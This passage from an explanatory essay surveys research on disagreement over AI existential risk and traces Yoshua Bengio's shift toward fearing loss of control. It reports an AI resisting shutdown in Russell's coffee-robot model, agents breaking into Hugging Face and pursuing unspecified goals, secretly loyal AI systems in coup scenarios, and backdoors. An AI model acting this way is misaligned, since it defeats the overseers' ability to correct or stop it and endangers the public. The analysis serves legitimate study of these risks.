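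The distinction helps explain why skeptics can keep accepting some AI risks without coming to accept others. Someone who sees AI as a tool can take misuse as seriously as anyone without feeling any need to worry about AI having goals of its own. But correlated beliefs don't show that experts belong to two separate camps. Height and weight are correlated too, yet most people are neither very tall nor very short. The average answer on whether future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

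### Would they worry if they knew more?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in control is useful for almost any goal, as in Gates's example of the AI chief executive. Sixty-three percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) A third knew as little about the alignment problem.

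People who knew these terms were more worried, so Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. If he is right, skeptics could be persuaded mostly by teaching them about the research, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Only 15 percent of the people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But about 26 people knew the term well, so the 15 percent is roughly four people.

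Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance causes skepticism, or that teaching skeptics the terms would change their minds. People who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. A person's job may also explain both the worry and the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship in AI safety, and they know the vocabulary because they use it at work. They made up about a tenth of respondents, but probably a much larger share of the two dozen or so who knew instrumental convergence well.

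About half of the respondents also accepted that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term for the theory that predicts this. Some evidently knew the idea but not its name, or found it plausible when they read it in the survey.

To test whether reading changes minds, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" summarizes the worry about alignment. Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" warns mainly about other technologies. The third text, a vivid scenario of the near future, came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, served as the baseline because it avoided general AI and extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading.

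Readers' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Because the baseline article was about misuse, the survey happened to compare a text on a risk most skeptics accept with texts on risks they doubt, and neither kind changed readers' concern much.

Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews, but the test was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The excerpts also took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn a subject.

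Gates's interviews gave people more time, with mixed results. Thirty of the researchers who called the alignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment before, so a clear explanation may have been all they needed. But 40 others heard the same explanation and did not call the argument valid. Those who already knew about alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

### Eight weeks of argument

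The Forecasting Research Institute gave skeptics much more time. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. By the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Critics suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI.

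*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 skeptics, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament, and 11 people who were expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 percent. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

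The skeptics began with background reading on AI risk. Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they had to summarize each other's views before looking for what divided them. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

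The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 barely changed, rising from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, which left a gap of about 20 percentage points. But the skeptics' average estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

Six worried participants lowered their estimates, though not necessarily because the skeptics had the better arguments. Three credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk after GPT-4's release, and a fourth had decided that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive.

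That participant's reason shows a limit of the study. Rosenberg and colleagues counted as an existential catastrophe only extinction or a collapse that would keep the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If AI systems took permanent control of a large and prosperous human population, that would not count. So the main forecast measures disagreement about mass death better than disagreement about loss of control. But the definition doesn't fully explain the gap between the two groups. When asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the worried group gave a median probability of 32 percent and the skeptics 1 percent.

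The study is stronger evidence than Field's survey against the idea that skeptics doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' views closely matched what the opponents had written. The skeptics listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern. One of them, writing from a worried participant's point of view, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". These skeptics clearly knew the case they were rejecting, though Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

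Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and only two came from the tournament's pool of domain experts, which included people who studied other dangers, such as engineered diseases. One skeptic told the others, about a forecast of computing costs, "I’m operating completely outside of my area of expertise". The result is therefore good evidence about careful generalists but weak evidence about machine learning researchers such as LeCun and Ng. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

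Other scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Many of those scholars had run new studies together and could learn from the results, whereas people arguing about what will happen by 2100 have no such results.

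### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The institute responded by looking for cruxes, which in ordinary debate are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe as much as possible on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on 33.

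One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If q is the chance of a yes, then

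p = q × p(yes) + (1 − q) × p(no),

where p is today's probability of catastrophe and the other two are the probabilities after each answer. Suppose a skeptic at 1 percent gives some warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing. She would rise to 3.37 percent if it appeared and fall to 0.41 percent if it didn't. The equation holds, since 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1. Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers to show what a relatively informative question looks like, and yet even the alarming answer leaves her far below 20 percent. The median skeptic started at 0.1 percent, and could not consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1 percent.

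An event that a skeptic thinks very unlikely could still have an enormous effect on their views if it happened, but it adds little to the average change because it is so unlikely.

The two groups also looked for different evidence. Worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while skeptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI actually trying to gain power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the skeptics. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, mattered little to either group. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because people treat a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of new evidence.

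Later events fit the skeptics' account of themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view of where AI risk arises through a year of debate, then revised it after agents broke into Hugging Face. But Rosenberg and colleagues had also foreseen a problem with such evidence. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely may expect a warning sign to appear only in some harmless, technical sense. LeCun reacted to the break-in roughly this way, blaming leaky sandboxes.

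### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause any of a broader set of severe harms within the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

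The worried group and the skeptics disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

The harms on the list could come from misuse or accidents as well as from misaligned AI, so a skeptic could reach 30 percent by expecting people to do terrible things with AI over many centuries, without expecting them to lose control of it. The figure does show that some people with tiny estimates for this century take AI's dangers seriously. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

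### A book talk and a podcast

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken at the start and end. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for 35, partly with objections collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and responses from 89 of them could be matched across both surveys.

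Participants estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The table excludes the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
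|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The hour-long talk at Harvard changed newcomers' views more than eight weeks changed the forecasters' views, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, ten times the figure for AI researchers on the comparable AI Impacts question. People answered the second survey just after the talk, with the speaker still in the room, and nobody has checked whether the change lasted. Soares also helped write the paper.

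The results by familiarity are more useful. Listeners new to the arguments changed their views most, as Field's explanation predicts. But before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who didn't, which the explanation does not predict. The result for experts depends on only two people who lowered their estimates.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests why more information may not be enough to change minds. It breaks arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast into premises and looks for those where the disagreement begins. Factual claims made up 39 percent of the premises about existential risk but only 19 percent of these root disagreements. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40 percent of the root disagreements, and forecasts for another 26 percent. For example, two people can accept every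 fact about a break-in by AI agents and still disagree about what more capable agents would do. Podcast guests aren't a sample of researchers, but the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration disagreed in a similar way.

Opinion in the field may be moving for reasons that none of these studies tested. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could support this out of fear of misuse or job losses without believing that AI will escape human control.

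## Yoshua Bengio: a researcher whose concern did widen

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about AI far more than most participants in those studies. For years he warned about misuse and concentrated power and dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, much as LeCun and Ng still do. In 2023 he began to warn that people could lose control of AI. He published essays throughout the change, and his interviews go back to 2016, so readers can compare his explanation of the change with what he said at the time.

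### What Bengio accepted before 2023

In January 2016, Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Bengio whether AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio answered that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said machines were still so dumb that he used to think the field's name should be "artificial stupidity". He was more worried about bad military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong user discussed the interview and grouped him with Ng and LeCun as a public skeptic.

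A year later he attended a Future of Life Institute conference on beneficial AI. Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, reports that he had thought less about AI safety before and hadn't known the people who worked on it. He found Stuart Russell's proposals inspiring but thought the speakers had paid too little attention to people who use AI unethically. He signed the conference's principles but objected to the word "assured" in the one that said designers should assure that an AI system's goals match human values, because complete alignment might not be possible.

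That September he told Axios (*Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*) that the concentration of wealth and power in big technology companies was dangerous for democracy. He explained that the leading company gets more data and customers, which attract the best scientists and increase its lead. He wanted governments to enforce antitrust law.

In an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Bengio added discrimination and mass surveillance to the list. He had also signed a letter to a Korean university that seemed to be heading toward research on autonomous weapons, and the university responded that it would avoid military systems that leave people out of the decision. When Ford asked about superintelligence, Bengio said, "I’m not concerned about these things". He called such scenarios science fiction and made the distraction argument,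 that fear of them might be drawing attention away from problems governments could act on now. He signed the extinction statement five years later.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate (LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*). Russell challenged them on Facebook, and Bengio mediated. A LessWrong user preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

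Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is p and a delivered coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

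LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. The model could include a safeguard as a penalty c for harming the person, which makes pressing worth 1 − c, so the robot presses only if p is greater than c. A penalty of 10 would always stop it. Russell did not dispute that a designer could fix this one case, but he worried that nobody can write down everything people value, so a powerful machine will find harms that carry no penalty. Zador argued that attacking people would be risky for the robot, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

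Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He also worried that a foolish or greedy person might release dangerous AI, which would not have to be superintelligent to do harm. He thought machines much more powerful than people were "not for tomorrow".

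His last comment came close to an extension argument. He wrote that as companies, governments and perhaps one day AI systems gain power, they can more easily exploit the gap between their goals and the common good. The damage also grows, and could eventually threaten all of society and leave little time to react. Bengio had connected concentrated power with misalignment more than three years before he treated loss of control as urgent.

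### The winter of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Bengio recalls that he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, although he suspected that OpenAI had mainly used more computing power and longer training or better data. He had thought AI lacked deliberate reasoning, and had spent over two years on a method that might provide it. He concluded that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away, instead of the decades or centuries he had once expected.

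Bengio signed the pause letter on March 29, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier, but an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. He mentioned that someone might build autonomous AI that departs from human goals, but his main concern was what malicious or careless people could do with the new tools. He also warned about concentrated power and distanced himself from longtermism. On May 18 his public warnings were still about democracy and "the very nature of truth" (Snyder (2023), in *Yoshua Bengio urges governments to move fast on AI*).

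Four days later he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which begins with a person who deliberately orders a superintelligent AI to destroy humanity. Bengio wrote that this possibility alone would justify large investments in prevention. He then turned to harm that nobody intends. An army or a company might give its AI agents more autonomy to beat a rival, and an agent might adopt a harmful subgoal. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus to reduce the human population. The LessWrong commenter who planned how to persuade Ng had proposed presenting the risks in the same order.

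By the time he testified to the Senate on July 25, Bengio was listing deliberate misuse, accidental harm and loss of control together. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he wrote that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

In the August essay, Bengio also explains why he had not worried earlier. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 and understood its argument about misalignment, but he had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. The AI systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also writes that researchers want to think of themselves as doing good, so they brush aside the thought that their work could be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

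### Which step did the work

Bengio had worried about misuse for seven years and had known Russell's argument for nearly four, but neither had made him fear that people would soon lose control of AI. That winter, he changed his estimate of when highly capable AI would arrive. His account suggests that the new estimate made both misuse and loss of control seem more dangerous, rather than that his worry about misuse led him to worry about loss of control.

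A formula he published in June 2023 shows how that could happen. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will order such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
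- D: if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Suppose a researcher puts B at 50 percent, C at 20 percent and D at 80 percent. If she puts A at only 2 percent, the risk from misuse alone is 0.2 percent and the risk from misalignment alone is 0.08 percent. Then she sees GPT-4 and raises A to 30 percent. The two risks rise to 3 percent and 1.2 percent, each 15 times as high as before, although she has learned nothing new about human malice or alignment.

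Thinking about misuse may still have helped Bengio take loss of control seriously. In his August account, he was struck by how cheaply someone could turn a harmless chatbot toward malicious ends, and by how AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into an agent. A person could use AutoGPT's technique to commit a crime, or use it innocently and lose control of the result. His essays also moved from malicious people in April to unintended rogue AI in late May, as an extension argument would predict. But he called the malicious case the simplest to understand, so he may have put it first to help his readers.

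A shorter timeline can't be the whole explanation either. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun, too, now thought human-level AI could be a few years to a couple of decades away. LeCun did not become alarmed, perhaps because he was sure that AI would be built with safeguards. In the 2019 exchange, he had written that controlling AI would be "much, much easier" than controlling people, and had compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. Someone sure of this has no reason to worry that AI will arrive sooner. Bengio had doubted since at least 2017 that anyone could guarantee alignment, and the most plausible explanation is that the new timeline made this doubt urgent. He says that he read more about AI safety as his concern grew, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

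This explanation depends heavily on Bengio's memory, and his accounts differ in places. In August he recalled expecting human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but in June he had put his old range at 20 to 100 years. In 2018 he had told Ford that it was "useless to guess a date", so he may have worked out his earlier estimate afterward. He described his reaction to ChatGPT to TIME as "visceral", but wrote in his essay that he began by looking for mistakes. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he hadn't taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, and that "love, not fear" had made him change course. These versions are compatible, since a grandfather has more to fear from a danger 10 years away than from one 100 years away. But he gives different weight to evidence and emotion in them, and he acknowledges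 that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

One person's history also can't establish what caused the change. Thousands of other researchers used ChatGPT that winter without coming to fear extinction. Hinton's case is some evidence that AI's abilities mattered, since he said that spring that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). But Bengio and Hinton are longtime colleagues who discuss each other's arguments, so their cases are not independent.

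### Bengio and the unpersuaded

Bengio disagrees with some skeptics about timelines more than with others. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI that outperforms people at nearly everything anytime soon, and Mitchell's argument in 2023 depended on such AI being far off. All three might become more worried if they came to share Bengio's timeline. Marcus already accepts that superintelligence could come relatively soon, but he still isn't convinced that it would kill everyone.

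Commercial ties explain less. Bengio stayed at his university when Hinton joined Google and LeCun joined Facebook, and he told Ford that he valued the freedom to work for the common good. That freedom may have made it easier for him to criticize the industry. But he also had business interests, having advised IBM and co-founded Element AI, which sold AI services to large businesses (Knight (2018), in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*). Hinton changed his mind after years at Google, while Narayanan, Mitchell and Bender have academic careers and remain skeptical. Bengio now has an institutional interest in the danger, because LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). But that money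 can't explain why he changed his mind, since it came well afterward.

Bengio does not fit neatly into either cluster in Field's survey, because he thinks AI can be a tool or an agent depending on how people build it. In May 2023 he wrote that language models had little or no agency but that developers could easily add it, and that the safest AI would have none. He differs in this from Ng and Mitchell, who picture AI mainly as a tool. He differs less from LeCun, who wants to build machines that plan toward goals and trusts engineers to constrain them.

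The two men therefore interpreted the Hugging Face break-in differently. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had coordinated toward "goals nobody had specified". In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, he called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. By then he had been warning about such behavior for three years.

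Bengio also heard the case for concern from people he trusted. David Krueger, a doctoral student in his laboratory, wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the 2016 interview that they had talked about the issue several times and that Bengio had "moved". Seven years later, Bengio thanked Krueger in his essay about changing his mind. Bengio had also admired Russell's work since 2017. LeCun, by contrast, complained during the 2019 exchange that Russell had called him stupid, and Gebru and Bender distrust the safety movement as a whole.

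But trust hasn't been enough to persuade LeCun. In July 2024, while the two were on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he had debated "my friend Yann LeCun" many times and that their views on some of these issues were still very different. Krueger had also thought in 2016 that LeCun and Ng were becoming concerned about extinction, but a decade later neither is.

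## Does accepting one risk commit a person to the other?

LeCun and Ng have heard the case for loss of control from people they respect, and they still reject it while accepting other dangers. Their position would be inconsistent if the risks they accept implied a risk of losing control. Extension arguments are attempts to show this implication, starting from misuse, concentrated power or the buildup of ordinary harms.

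### From misuse to misalignment

The argument from misuse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system could help a person cause mass harm.
2. A system that can give that much help could cause the harm by itself if it had the aim.
3. Some systems will pursue such an aim without a person directing them.
4. Therefore, an AI system could cause mass harm without a person directing it.

Skeptics mostly deny that an AI system would pursue harmful aims without human direction. One can also doubt that a system able to help people cause harm could cause it alone. Ng doubts this for bioweapons, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. His argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, which an AI agent can carry out alone.

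The ability to do harm, however great, doesn't imply any tendency to do it. People who see AI as a tool expect it to be like a bulldozer, which can flatten a house but doesn't choose which one, while people who fear misalignment expect it to be more like a demolition crew, which might go to the wrong address.

The table uses a cyberattack to show what changes as the human operator does less. Suppose a criminal named Mara wants to extort $1 million by locking companies' records. She has less control in each successive row, and the last row involves no criminal.

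| What happens | Did a person want a crime? | Can a person stop it? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara asks a chatbot for advice and types every command herself | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| She names a water company, and an agent works out how to break in | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| She tells the agent to choose the victims but to leave hospitals alone | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| The agent attacks a hospital anyway, because hospitals pay quickly | Yes | Yes | Misuse and misalignment |
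| Mara orders it to stop, but it has copied itself abroad and keeps going | Yes | No | Misuse that has become loss of control |
| An honest firm tells an agent to collect a debt, and it locks the customer's records until the customer pays | No | Perhaps | Misalignment, and loss of control if nobody can stop it |

Suppose Mara uses an AI agent to commit a crime. Misalignment starts when the agent attacks a hospital against her orders. Misuse becomes loss of control later, when she can no longer stop the agent. Her intentions don't distinguish these stages, since she wants a crime throughout.

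*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) sorts disasters by who wanted them. In misuse the people involved wanted the bad outcome, in misalignment the AI did, and in an accident nobody in power did. Grace finds these categories less helpful for specific scenarios. For example, an AI system might give some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't care about, even though they didn't want the damage.

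Richard Ngo, drawing on research he did at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argued that once AI systems are agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something on their own, and that what follows will look much like misalignment "except for the very first bit". He prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of it. Much of the technical work also overlaps. A company that monitors users for criminal requests can use much of the same equipment to monitor its agents. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave badly, is similar to finding a model that will change its behavior when it gets the opportunity.

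This is a good argument for shared defenses, because the water company needs the same software repairs whether Mara or an agent begins the attack. But skeptics, who accept that criminals will order such attacks, doubt that an agent will begin one without an order. The break-in at Hugging Face has made it hard to say that this never happens, though it doesn't show how often it will happen or how much harm it could do.

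### Would AI have such aims?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss the disputed premise more carefully than most. They openly assume that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses people at virtually all mental work, will pursue goals. They invite readers who doubt this to treat pursuing goals as part of the definition, and add that companies have strong incentives to build agents rather than mere tools. Companies have since built many agents, so that part of the argument has held up well. A skeptic can still doubt that the agents' goals will lead them to seize power.

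Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two reasons for that doubt. One, from a paper by Sharadin, is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, while seizing it takes a lot of effort. They reply that it would take a vastly superior system little effort. They also think companies will want agents with open-ended goals. An agent told to "maximize pleasure" could always use more resources, whereas one told to "have fun tonight" would soon have enough.

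The other reason is that training may produce a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations, instead of a planner that pursues one goal everywhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that very capable systems will probably learn to plan because planning is so useful. Habits could also be dangerous if training rewarded a habit of seizing resources.

They conclude that the case for a takeover is credible but not established, and that it would take extensive empirical evidence to establish. They also grant that a misaligned system may be less dangerous if its goals are limited or it acts from habit. A skeptic who expects companies to sell agents with narrow tasks and deadlines could therefore accept much of their reasoning without expecting a takeover.

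Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask readers who still doubt that AI will seek power to imagine that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth, and that nobody can predict whether they come in peace. Most people would find this alarming even without an argument that the aliens were hostile. Ng had mentioned aliens for the opposite purpose, as an example of a danger that nobody can disprove. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's version the aliens are certain to arrive, so the comparison should worry only people who expect superintelligent AI.

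The argument from misuse therefore also needs a premise about how capable AI will become, and when. Swoboda and colleagues point out that misuse and misaligned goals could each lead to extinction, but on different assumptions about what AI can do. Misuse doesn't require general intelligence. They cite an experiment in which a repurposed drug-design system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. The case for a takeover typically assumes AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, because the system would have to defeat people trying to stop it. So a person can consistently fear that criminals will misuse next year's models and think that a takeover is a century away.

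Misuse and misalignment also differ in how far the AI system has to obey. Mara can't extort money with an agent that ignores her, so her crime requires an agent that is at least partly aligned with her. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse seems to need sufficiently aligned AI. A single attack may need only a little alignment, since the agent has to follow orders only once. Someone who wanted to rule a country with AI would need systems that stayed aligned with them for years, even as that person's goals changed.

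### From concentrated power to AI-enabled coups

Even dictators have needed soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describe three ways in which such systems could help a small group seize a state:

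- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. If workers then went on strike, he could replace them too.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems built to serve her while they appeared to serve the public. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into the next generation, until an army bought it without knowing.
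- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack military robots or design weapons without employees who might expose them.

They illustrate this with a story set in 2030. Nathan Reeves, who runs a government project to build superintelligence, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them make every later system secretly loyal to him, including those that control the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He doesn't need many robots at first, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

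LeCun and Ng fear concentrated power, so they could find a coup using AI more believable than a takeover by AI itself. In the story, the machines do what Reeves tells them. Someone who wants to extend the story to loss of control has to add that the machines might disobey. A commenter on the LessWrong version explains how a coup would make disobedience more dangerous. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader couldn't easily use people to supervise the AI systems and would have to trust the systems. If the systems had other aims, the leader would already have removed everyone who could stop them.

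This is a better extension argument than the one from misuse, because it includes a way for AI systems to gain control of an army without fighting for it. But it still depends on the premise that the systems have aims of their own. The same commenter notes that if the systems obediently handed power to the coup's leader, that would be a sign that alignment was going well.

That success is part of the problem for someone whose main fear is a coup. A company that learned to make AI do exactly what its operator wants would have solved one version of alignment and given Reeves the loyal army he needs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a real example of this tension. Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback from another AI system instead of people, and the paper that introduced it acknowledges that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A skeptic who fears concentrated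 power could therefore distrust alignment research without being inconsistent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system aligned with one group can serve that group against everyone else, but this wouldn't follow if it were aligned with everyone whose interests matter. One commenter on the coup post proposed building systems that resist being used for bad purposes. Such a system would refuse to help Reeves. But it would also sometimes disobey the people in charge of it, who would have to trust its judgment about when to do so. Another commenter objected that if its values turned out to be terrible, people might be unable to change them.

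Remedies for the two dangers also overlap elsewhere. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of their behavior, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. All of these could also expose a system with aims that nobody gave it. Davidson suggests that fear of a coup might persuade the world to slow down even if fear of an AI takeover doesn't. People would then support the same policy for different reasons, though LeCun could still reject it if the slowdown left a few companies in charge.

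Opening the models themselves is harder to agree on. Ngo notes that people who fear bioweapons made by terrorists usually want to keep powerful models closed. If the main danger is a state's weapons program, they might want more open models, because the state will have powerful AI anyway and defenders need it too. So a person can change their view on open models, LeCun's favorite remedy, without changing their view on whether AI will obey.

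The two dangers can also compete for priority. In the coup post, Davidson argues that preventing coups deserves much more work even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter replied that this ratio could instead count against preventing coups. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of humanity's future, a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of it, and a successful human coup would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 20 percent, the expected loss is 20 percent of the future's value, compared with 10 percent after a coup, so the coup would be the lesser evil.

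Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover near zero would reach the opposite answer, because the coup would then mean a 10 percent loss and prevent almost nothing. The calculation is unreliable even for someone who fears AI, since a coup might make an AI takeover easier and wouldn't necessarily end competition between countries. But it shows how two people could agree that concentrated power is dangerous and still disagree about whether stopping it should come first.

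### From ordinary harms to a permanent loss

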